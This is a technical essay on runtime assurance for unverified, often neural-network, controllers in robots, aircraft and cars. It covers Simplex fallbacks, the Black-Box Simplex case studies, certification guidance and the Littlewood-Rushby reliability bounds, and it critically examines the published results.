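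| | RC proved in advance | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | The system starts in a safe state where M or G is true. | The engineer supplies a permanently safe sequence for the starting state. |
| Premise 2 | Until the next check, no behaviour of the AC can make the plant unsafe or unrecoverable. | The decision module accepts only permanently safe sequences. |
| Premise 3 | The RC keeps the plant safe from every state in G. | The last command keeps the plant safe from every state in which an accepted sequence ends. |
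| Onboard calculation | Evaluate M. | Simulate a complete recovery. |
| Trusted software | The RC and the decision module | The decision module, including its simulator and the stored sequence |

Premise 3 is therefore still needed, but it covers less. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) states the remaining part explicitly. Its algorithm, gatekeeper, checks a path that follows the AC's plan for a while and then a backup trajectory, which must reach a chosen set within a fixed time. A backup controller takes over inside that set. This finite check proves safety for all future time, provided the backup controller can keep the plant safe once it is in the set. Engineers must establish this condition beforehand, but the set can be much smaller than the recoverable region.

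The decision module has more to do and is harder to verify. Hobbs and colleagues note that its simulator usually calculates the state only at selected moments, so designers have to use finer steps or add a margin. The module also has to start early to allow for its own computing time, and test the sequence from the state expected when the computation finishes.

A computer restart is also more dangerous than with a proved RC, which can take over afterwards from any state in its recoverable region. A restarted decision module has no commands to play unless the stored sequence and a record of the plant's progress through it have survived in memory.

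### Robots crossing a circle

In their first case study, Sheikhi and colleagues simulated robots that start at rest, evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 10 units, and have to reach the opposite side. The robots must stay at least 1.7 units apart. Their top speed is 2 units per second, and each control cycle lasts 0.3 seconds.

Both controllers use model-predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a planned path over a short horizon, here ten cycles. The AC steers the robots towards their targets, and the RC steers them out of the circle. Both penalise robots for being close together, but this penalty does not guarantee the required distance between them. Sheikhi and colleagues made the controllers less reliable by limiting the number of steps the optimiser could take.

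In a run with seven robots, the RC proposed an unsafe sequence in cycle 11. The decision module rejected it, and the previous sequence took all the robots safely out of the circle. The researchers kept the AC switched off afterwards to demonstrate the recovery. In a run with 12 robots, the decision module rejected ten proposals. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer together than 1.724 units.

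However, the test for permanent safety can accept unsafe sequences. Each sequence ends with zero acceleration, so the robots then move in straight lines. The decision module accepts the sequence if the robots have kept their distance so far and the lines ahead of them do not cross. But two lines can run closer together than 1.7 units without crossing. Suppose one robot moves east at 1 unit per second, and another starts 5 units behind it and 1 unit to the side, moving east at 2 units per second. Their paths never cross, but after five seconds the second robot passes the first at a distance of 1 unit. The decision module should instead calculate the smallest future distance between each pair of robots, which takes one short formula per pair.

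### Neural networks in charge of F-16s

The second case study uses a detailed simulation of the F-16 with 16 state variables per aircraft. The aircraft start on a circle, all flying towards its centre at the same height and speed (807 feet per second). The advanced controller sends each one straight to the opposite side.

The RC consists of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu's original decision table took up hundreds of gigabytes, so its developers reduced it and trained neural networks to approximate the result. Sheikhi and colleagues had good reason not to trust these networks here, because most analysis of the system covers only two aircraft, and its design assumes that an aircraft begins to turn immediately, whereas an F-16 has to roll first.

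They compared the networks alone with Black-Box Simplex, which made a decision every two seconds:

| Aircraft | Diameter of the circle | Closest distance with the networks alone | Required distance | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,500 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,500 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 7 | 70,000 ft | 277 ft | 1,500, 1,000 or 500 ft | Above the requirement each time |
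| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500 ft | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but caused much larger detours than Black-Box Simplex did. Groups of seven and 15 aircraft formed a kind of roundabout, although nobody had programmed one.

Sheikhi and colleagues do not report how many unsafe proposals or interventions there were for the aircraft, so these results do not show how often the fallback failed. They also do not describe any wind or sensor errors. The half-foot margin in the last row is enough only if the aircraft behave almost exactly as the simulator predicts, although 1,500 feet is three times the 500-foot threshold for a near collision.

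An acceptable sequence must end with every aircraft banked at less than 15 degrees and all the distances between them growing for several seconds. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speed, a growing distance between them keeps growing. But an F-16 banked at 15 degrees still turns about 0.6 degrees per second at this speed. The decision module therefore also has to simulate the aircraft levelling their wings.

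On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If a single processor simulates the aircraft one after another, it can cover about 110 seconds of flight between decisions for one aircraft, but only about 7 seconds for each of 15. An avoidance manoeuvre for 15 aircraft probably takes longer than that, since crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. The RC also has to run the simulation to produce its sequence. A faster program or several processors could solve this, but the published figure doesn't show that the 15-aircraft system can run in real time.

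### When a poor fallback keeps failing the check

If the RC often proposes bad sequences, the plant stays safe but may be unable to do its job. In the robot experiment, a single conflict between two robots makes the decision module reject the sequence for the whole group. All the robots then head out of the circle, the AC regains control, another conflict arises, and the cycle repeats.

Sheikhi and colleagues reduced this problem with command blending. When a proposed sequence fails, the decision module replaces one robot's commands with those from the stored sequence and tests again. It continues until the mixture passes. In the worst case, every robot ends up on the stored sequence, which is already known to be safe. Each simulation lasted 200 cycles:

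| Robots | Reached their targets without blending | Reached their targets with blending | Average final distance without blending | Average final distance with blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% | 19.8 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 8% | 99% | 22.9 | 0.1 |
| 13 | 0% | 94% | 31.8 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 0% | 88% | 29.0 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 0% | 80% | 25.2 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 0% | 59% | 24.3 | 10.0 |

If the circle still had a radius of 10 units, each robot started 20 units from its target. In that case, without blending, robots in groups of 12 or more ended up further from their targets on average than they started.

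Sheikhi and colleagues say they ran each experiment 20 times. However, the averages and standard deviations for 11 and 12 robots without blending match what 12 runs would give if either all the robots or none arrived in each run. If so, the whole group succeeded in five of 12 runs with 11 robots and in one of 12 runs with 12 robots. The successful 12-robot run described earlier may therefore have been lucky.

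Progress also depends on which recoveries the decision module considers. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods on a simulated robot that has to pass a moving obstacle in a narrow hallway. The fallback drives the robot into a side pocket and waits there, or holds it near the goal if it has already arrived. All three methods kept the robot safe, but only one got it to the goal:

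- A backup control barrier function adjusts the AC's command so that the fallback can still succeed. It left the command unchanged in 28.8 percent of steps, and the robot kept retreating to the pocket.
- Model predictive shielding tests one command from the AC followed by the fallback, much like Black-Box Simplex. The AC kept control in 55.3 percent of steps, but the robot again kept retreating.
- The gatekeeper algorithm searches up to 10 seconds ahead for a later moment to switch to the fallback. The robot waited in the pocket while the obstacle passed once, then drove to the goal. The AC was in control in 87.5 percent of steps.

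Switching to the fallback later can be safe even when switching early is not, for example because the robot has by then reached a place where it can stop. Searching for a safe later switch requires more simulation, although a parallel version of the search considerably reduced the average computing time.

*Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) describes a version of gatekeeper for unknown environments. The planner may propose backup trajectories that violate the safety constraints, so a validation step removes the unsafe ones. The robot then follows the valid path that leaves the advanced controller in charge longest, or continues on its previous path if none is valid.

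Both schemes need a decision module that has the plans of everything it protects. For groups of robots, *R3R* (2025) removes the central computer. Each robot plans on its own schedule and broadcasts a path that ends in a permanently safe backup trajectory. A robot can adopt a new path only after checking it against the paths its neighbours have committed to. No single computer has to simulate the whole group, but the robots have to receive each other's broadcasts.

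### When a proof in advance is worth more

The case for proving the RC in advance is strongest when recovery takes a long time and disturbances are significant. A proved RC measures the state in every cycle and corrects its course. Black-Box Simplex plays back its stored commands without correcting them, so small errors accumulate.

Sheikhi and colleagues tested seven robots with disturbances of up to 0.02 units in each component of position and velocity per cycle. Computing the reachable states took about 2 milliseconds of the 300-millisecond cycle, compared with about 1.5 milliseconds when the only errors were in the initial measurements. The main difficulty is that the effects of the disturbances accumulate. They can shift a robot along each axis by up to 0.64 units after 12 cycles and about 32 units after 100, which is larger than the circle. Eventually, the disturbances can turn two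 robots towards each other, so no sequence that ends in constant zero acceleration is permanently safe. The timing test therefore shows that the decision module can compute the reachable states quickly, but not that an acceptable sequence exists.

One remedy is to end the sequence in a region where a feedback controller, which engineers must verify in advance, can hold the plant against disturbances. Letting the RC propose sequences that begin with its own command would also help. In the published design, every new sequence begins with the AC's command, so while the AC keeps proposing dangerous commands, the decision module cannot replace its old recovery with one based on newer measurements.

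A proof in advance also suits a slow computer better than checks during operation do. Hobbs and colleagues note that vibration, radiation and limits on size, weight and power restrict the computers that some vehicles can carry. Aircraft designers may have to make a system work on older aircraft, which favours simple fallbacks such as climbing or turning at a fixed rate. Sheikhi and colleagues themselves say that Black-Box Simplex is a poor choice if the checks often run out of time.

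Checks during operation are more useful when the plant is too complicated for a proof or its surroundings keep changing. The 15 F-16s together have 240 state variables, far more than the usual methods for computing a recoverable region can handle. When Sheikhi and colleagues changed the required distance between aircraft, they only had to change a number in the decision module. Building the new distance into the original system would have required recomputing the decision table and retraining the networks.

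The proof can also be a learned certificate, such as a barrier function in the form of a neural network. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) verifies such a certificate during operation for the states the system could soon reach, instead of verifying it for every state beforehand.

For many machines, the best choice is to combine a proof with checks during operation. Engineers could prove that a fixed-wing drone can circle safely in a small area despite wind, then let an unverified optimiser find routes to that area. The decision module would only have to check each route as far as the circle, and a poor optimiser could delay the drone without making it unsafe.

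## What the reduction saves in verification, certification and reliability

The three premises let engineers leave the AC out of the safety proof, and a learned AC is usually the part they have no good way to verify. This saves work only if the remaining parts are easier to verify and certification authorities accept the argument.

### What leaves the proof and what stays in it

The AC's source code, network weights, training data and training method all leave the proof, and so does every later version of them. The AC's perception software leaves too, as long as the decision module and the RC don't use it. Six things remain:

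| Part | What someone still has to show |
|---|---|
| RC | It keeps S true from every state in G. |
| Switch condition | No AC within the stated limits can make the plant unsafe or unrecoverable between two checks. |
| Decision module | Its software evaluates M correctly and on time. |
| Plant model | The real machine moves as the model predicts, within known errors. |
| Isolation | The AC cannot bypass, stop or delay the other parts. |
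| Measurements | The sensors determine the state well enough to test M. |

The saving applies only to S. A delivery robot that never hits anything may still take parcels to the wrong house, so its owners have to test for that separately. If the advanced controller is a simple thermostat, verifying it directly may take less work than adding a second controller and a switch.

In 2013, Clark and colleagues wrote that if a run-time mechanism provably bounds a system's behaviour, engineers may be able to rely more on that mechanism and less on exhaustive testing beforehand. Measured evidence of this saving is still hard to find. A convincing measurement would compare the cost of certifying the same vehicle with and without RTA.

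*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes two protection systems of very different size at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in the UK. Either system can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the system had to meet a target of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and needs no software. But this comparison does not measure a saving in effort, because the primary system still had to meet its reliability target.

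### Replacing the advanced controller

Separate verification helps most when the advanced controller (AC) changes often. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, point out that safety engineers normally want a critical system to change as little as possible, with each change recorded. Manufacturers of self-driving cars, by contrast, keep retraining their networks on fleet data, which leaves no readable record of what changed. Under the NASA rule, a retrained AC needs no new safety proof if it stays within the limits that the existing proof assumes.

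An update can break those limits even if the new AC drives better. In the braking example, with its limit at 100 metres, the proof assumes acceleration of at most 4 metres per second squared and a check every 0.5 seconds. Two updates would invalidate it:

- The new network is larger and slows the shared memory, so the monitor checks only every 0.6 seconds. A vehicle that just passes the check can now stop as late as 104 metres. To restore the guarantee, the engineer has to lower the limits to 38.7 metres and 17.6 metres per second.
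- The update comes with a motor setting that allows 5 metres per second squared. The vehicle can then stop as late as 102.7 metres. At 18 metres per second, the AC now has to give up control 37.8 metres from the start.

A move to a hilly district would have a similar effect without any change to the software, because the plant model assumes level ground.

Before each release, someone therefore has to confirm that the command limits, computing load and operating area still match the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends recording such assumptions in versioned contracts and revising them along with the model, its training data and its operating area. However, it lists certification over a system's whole life as an open research problem.

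The delivery robot built by Jäger and colleagues completed three successful runs under an unanalysed neural network. This shows that the arrangement can work on a real machine, but it provides almost no evidence of reliability. Even if the runs were independent and typical, three successes are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63 percent per run.

### How much credit certification guidance gives

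ASTM International publishes a standard on RTA for aircraft. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered unmanned aircraft and was meant to help applicants provide evidence to a civil aviation authority. Its successor, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was still the active edition in early 2026. It offers RTA "as an alternative to design-time assurance" for complex or unassured functions. In design-time assurance, the usual process, developers assess the risk from each component's failure and show before flight that the component is safe enough. The examples in an appendix to the standard include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural-network flight controller.

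The standard therefore gives credit for an unverified AC under several conditions. The designer must develop the RTA components to the level of assurance the safety analysis requires, and the monitor must receive assured data. The fallback's command must be ready when the switch selects it, and exactly one controller must supply the output at any time. The standard also warns against using RTA to make up for a badly designed AC.

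Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, take a stricter position. They wrote their preliminary recommendations at NASA's Ames Research Center to inform the US Federal Aviation Administration and the wider industry. Most of them correspond closely to the parts of the proof:

| Part of the proof | What Brat and Pai recommend |
|---|---|
| Premise 3 | Verify that the fallback is safe from any viable state once the monitor has detected a violation. |
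| Premise 2 | The monitor detects an impending violation early enough for the fallback to preserve safety. |
| Isolation | Conditions that make the complex function fail do not disable the monitor or the fallback. |
| Measurements | The monitor confirms that its inputs are valid and trusted. |
| Plant model | The operating conditions assumed during development match the real ones. |
| Return of control | Switching between the controllers does not cause instability. |

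But Brat and Pai also hold that RTA does not relieve developers of any duty to assure the AC, which they say differs from the ASTM standard. They reason that developers have to demonstrate the safety of the whole aircraft, and that evidence about the AC protects against unforeseen harmful interactions. They also argue that ASTM's warning about badly designed ACs supports their view, since one would use the usual assurance objectives to judge whether a design is bad.

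Civil aviation also has a position between these two, in which the developers of an AC need less evidence than they would without RTA, but still need some. Developers assign each function a development assurance level from A to D according to the harm that its failure could cause. Level A, the most demanding, is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. For passenger-carrying air taxis in the category with the strictest rules, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues conclude in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* that RTA can lower the level required of the AC, but that the monitor must meet the highest level required of the function. Littlewood and Rushby cite aircraft guidelines under which a Level C main channel and a Level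 A monitor can together make up a Level A system.

According to Torens and colleagues, most of the certification burden in an RTA design falls on the monitor and the decision logic. They try to reduce it by generating the monitor automatically. An engineer writes the safety conditions as equations in a language called RTLola, and a compiler turns them into code. The compiler prints each equation next to the code that implements it, so that a reviewer can compare the two.

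Their example shows why the monitor needs such close review. Part of the monitor checks the error in another aircraft's direction, which may be at most 0.8 degrees when that aircraft is more than 14 nautical miles away. At 30 kilometres (about 16 nautical miles), their formula gives an acceptable error of 0.7 degrees. The printed specification would raise an alarm anyway, because its comparison is the wrong way round. The printed code also lacks a pair of brackets and would calculate about −89 degrees. Both mistakes may have been made in preparing the figures. A reviewer could find the missing brackets by comparing the code with the equation next to it, but would have to check the aviation requirement to find the reversed comparison.

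### The possibly perfect channel

Certification authorities often set numerical targets, but a proof alone does not provide a number, because the proof or its assumptions may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby developed a way to account for this doubt. They consider two channels, either of which can make the system safe when a demand arises, such as the need to shut down a reactor. Channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability p_A. Channel B is simple and analysed thoroughly enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in operation. The probability that it is not perfect is p_B.

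The system is safe whenever A succeeds or B is perfect, so it can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of failure on a random demand is then at most

p_A × p_B

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the product is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

The multiplication is valid only if "A fails on this demand" and "B is imperfect" are independent events given p_A and p_B. Littlewood and Rushby argue that they are, because perfection is a fixed property of B's design. It does not vary from one demand to the next, so learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A will fail on the next demand.

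The same argument does not work for two failure rates. Suppose 1 percent of demands are difficult, and each channel fails on 10 percent of those and never on the others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying the two rates gives one system failure in a million demands. But even if the channels fail independently on difficult demands, both fail on 1 percent of them, or once in 10,000 demands overall. This is 100 times the multiplied rate, because a failure of one channel is a sign that the demand is difficult for the other too.

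The bound can greatly reduce testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, testers need about 300,000 realistic demands without a failure. To show that A alone fails at most once in 1,000, they need about 3,000, and the analysis of B replaces the other 297,000.

However, 10⁻⁵ is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99 percent chance that B is perfect and the system never fails in this way, and a 1 percent chance that the system fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. B is either perfect in every vehicle built to the same design or imperfect in all of them, so a larger fleet does not average out the risk.

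### What limits the reliability claim

Assessors do not know p_A and p_B exactly, and what they learn about one channel can change their opinion of the other. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, for example, B may be based on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that affect both channels:

probability of failure ≤ C + P_A × P_B

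Here P_A and P_B are the assessors' best estimates. With 10⁻⁵ for C, the total in the example is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both estimates improve to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays at about 10⁻⁵ because C dominates.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) continued this work. Littlewood and Rushby describe a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that needs no assumption about how the assessors' beliefs are related, and summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95 percent sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent sure that p_B is too, they can be 85 percent sure that the probability of system failure is below 10⁻⁸.

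An AC works continuously instead of waiting for demands, so Littlewood and Rushby use failure rates for systems with a monitor. The rate of undetected failures is at most

M₁ + F_A × P_B

F_A is the rate at which the AC would violate safety if nothing intervened, and M₁ covers equipment that both channels share, such as sensors. In a Simplex system, B must include everything needed for a rescue, so P_B covers the decision module, the RC and their isolation from the AC.

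Suppose the AC would violate safety once in 1,000 hours and P_B is 10⁻³. Apart from M₁, the system then fails at most once in a million hours. To reach one failure in a billion hours with the same P_B, the AC would have to fail no more than once in a million hours. Without evidence about the AC's failure rate, the formula gives no useful limit.

This supports Brat and Pai's stricter position. The safety proof does not require facts about the advanced controller's quality, but a numerical claim that allows for errors in the proof does. The controller's developers can supply these facts by testing, which is far easier than proving the network correct.

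### When a better controller makes the vehicle less safe

Many monitors have not been proved correct, and engineers judge them by their coverage, the share of the AC's dangerous situations that they resolve. Terrosi and colleagues showed by experiment that measuring coverage once and multiplying the uncovered share by the failure rate of each new AC can give wrong results.

They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions of it. Its monitor used a LiDAR and applied the brakes when an obstacle was too close. They drove each version through 2,400 scenarios until it crashed or reached its destination, then replayed each run with the monitor. The second and fifth versions were the safest without it:

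| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor (version 2 / version 5) | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 / 0.29 | 76% / 57% | 0.120 / 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 / 0.32 | 73% / 54% | 0.130 / 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 / 0.51 | 75% / 60% | 0.173 / 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 / 0.55 | 74% / 60% | 0.192 / 0.220 |

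In all four kinds of traffic, version 5 was safer than version 2 without the monitor but crashed more often with it. When the number of vehicles was doubled, version 5 had 26 percent fewer crashes than version 2 without the monitor and 18 percent more with it. An engineer who assumed the coverage had not changed would have underestimated version 5's average crash rate by 39 percent.

For example, suppose a monitor resolves 90 percent of situations with a parked car ahead and 20 percent of those with a cyclist coming from the side. Over a given distance, the old AC causes 90 of the first and 10 of the second, resulting in 9 + 8 = 17 crashes. Over the same distance, the new AC causes 10 of the first and 25 of the second. That is 65 percent fewer dangerous situations, but 1 + 20 = 21 crashes. The total can rise only if the new AC causes more of at least one kind of situation. If every kind becomes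 rarer, the car becomes safer even if the coverage falls.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to reassess the advanced controller and the monitor together whenever the advanced controller changes, which would cancel much of the expected saving. They present their result as proof that the effect exists and do not claim that it is common. Their car was so immature that even the best version crashed about every 3.5 kilometres without the monitor.

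A proved switch condition removes this objection within the limits of the model. If the premises hold, the system prevents every violation of S that any AC could cause, so its coverage is 100 percent and retraining cannot reduce it. Outside the model, coverage depends on the AC again. Suppose an engineer forgot to allow for slopes in the braking example. If the old AC always slows down on hills, the mistake may go unnoticed for years. A new AC that has learned to drive fast downhill exposes the mistake, even if it drives better everywhere else.

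Littlewood and Rushby's bound also withstands the objection, because it already assumes that an imperfect second channel never helps. A new AC changes F_A, but it cannot make an imperfect fallback perform worse than the bound assumes. P_B must then refer to perfection with every AC that the model allows. If assessors trust the fallback only because it worked for years with one AC, that evidence may not apply to the next.

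The bound does not account for the crashes that an imperfect monitor still prevents. The monitor in the experiment was certainly imperfect, so P_B was 1 and the bound for version 5 with twice the vehicles is 0.51 crashes per kilometre, although the measured rate was 0.204. Measured coverage therefore gives a lower estimate, but it may not hold for the next AC, whereas an estimate from a proof holds as long as the model is right.

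### The cost of unnecessary handovers

A monitor can be very safe by always switching to the RC. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore proposes three separate measures: the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and the performance lost. As an example of lost performance, the SOTER drone took 40 percent longer to complete its test course with both controllers than with the AC alone.

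False alarms add to the loss. In the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.4 to 1 percent of safe cases. If each of the simulation's ten steps per second counts as one case, that is one false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds on average, although many probably came in clusters. The crash figures do not include the effects of these alarms, because the researchers let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. On a real road, a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

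Littlewood and Rushby compare the two kinds of error by multiplying each rate by its cost. Suppose an AC would cause a collision once in 1,000 hours, a collision costs 1,000,000 units, and P_B is 10⁻². Leaving aside shared equipment, the monitor reduces the expected cost of collisions from 1,000 units per hour to 10. If the monitor also causes one unnecessary handover every 100 hours, these handovers add only 0.1 units per hour when each costs 10 units. If each costs 100,000 units, they add 1,000 units per hour, which is more than the monitor saves.

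An unnecessary intervention can be dangerous. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked their main displays. The monitor was programmed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have prevented the reset.

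In a Simplex system, premise 3 protects against this danger if G is true when an unnecessary handover occurs. The RC then keeps the plant safe, and the machine loses only time or comfort. Brat and Pai accept that more critical functions may justify a higher rate of false alarms.

Designers can also reduce false alarms in a way that makes the monitor useless. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer had calculated the right commands but could not send them. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to avoid false alarms, since the fuel-control computers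 had access to more sensors. The investigators recommended that the separate device always be able to trigger the warning.
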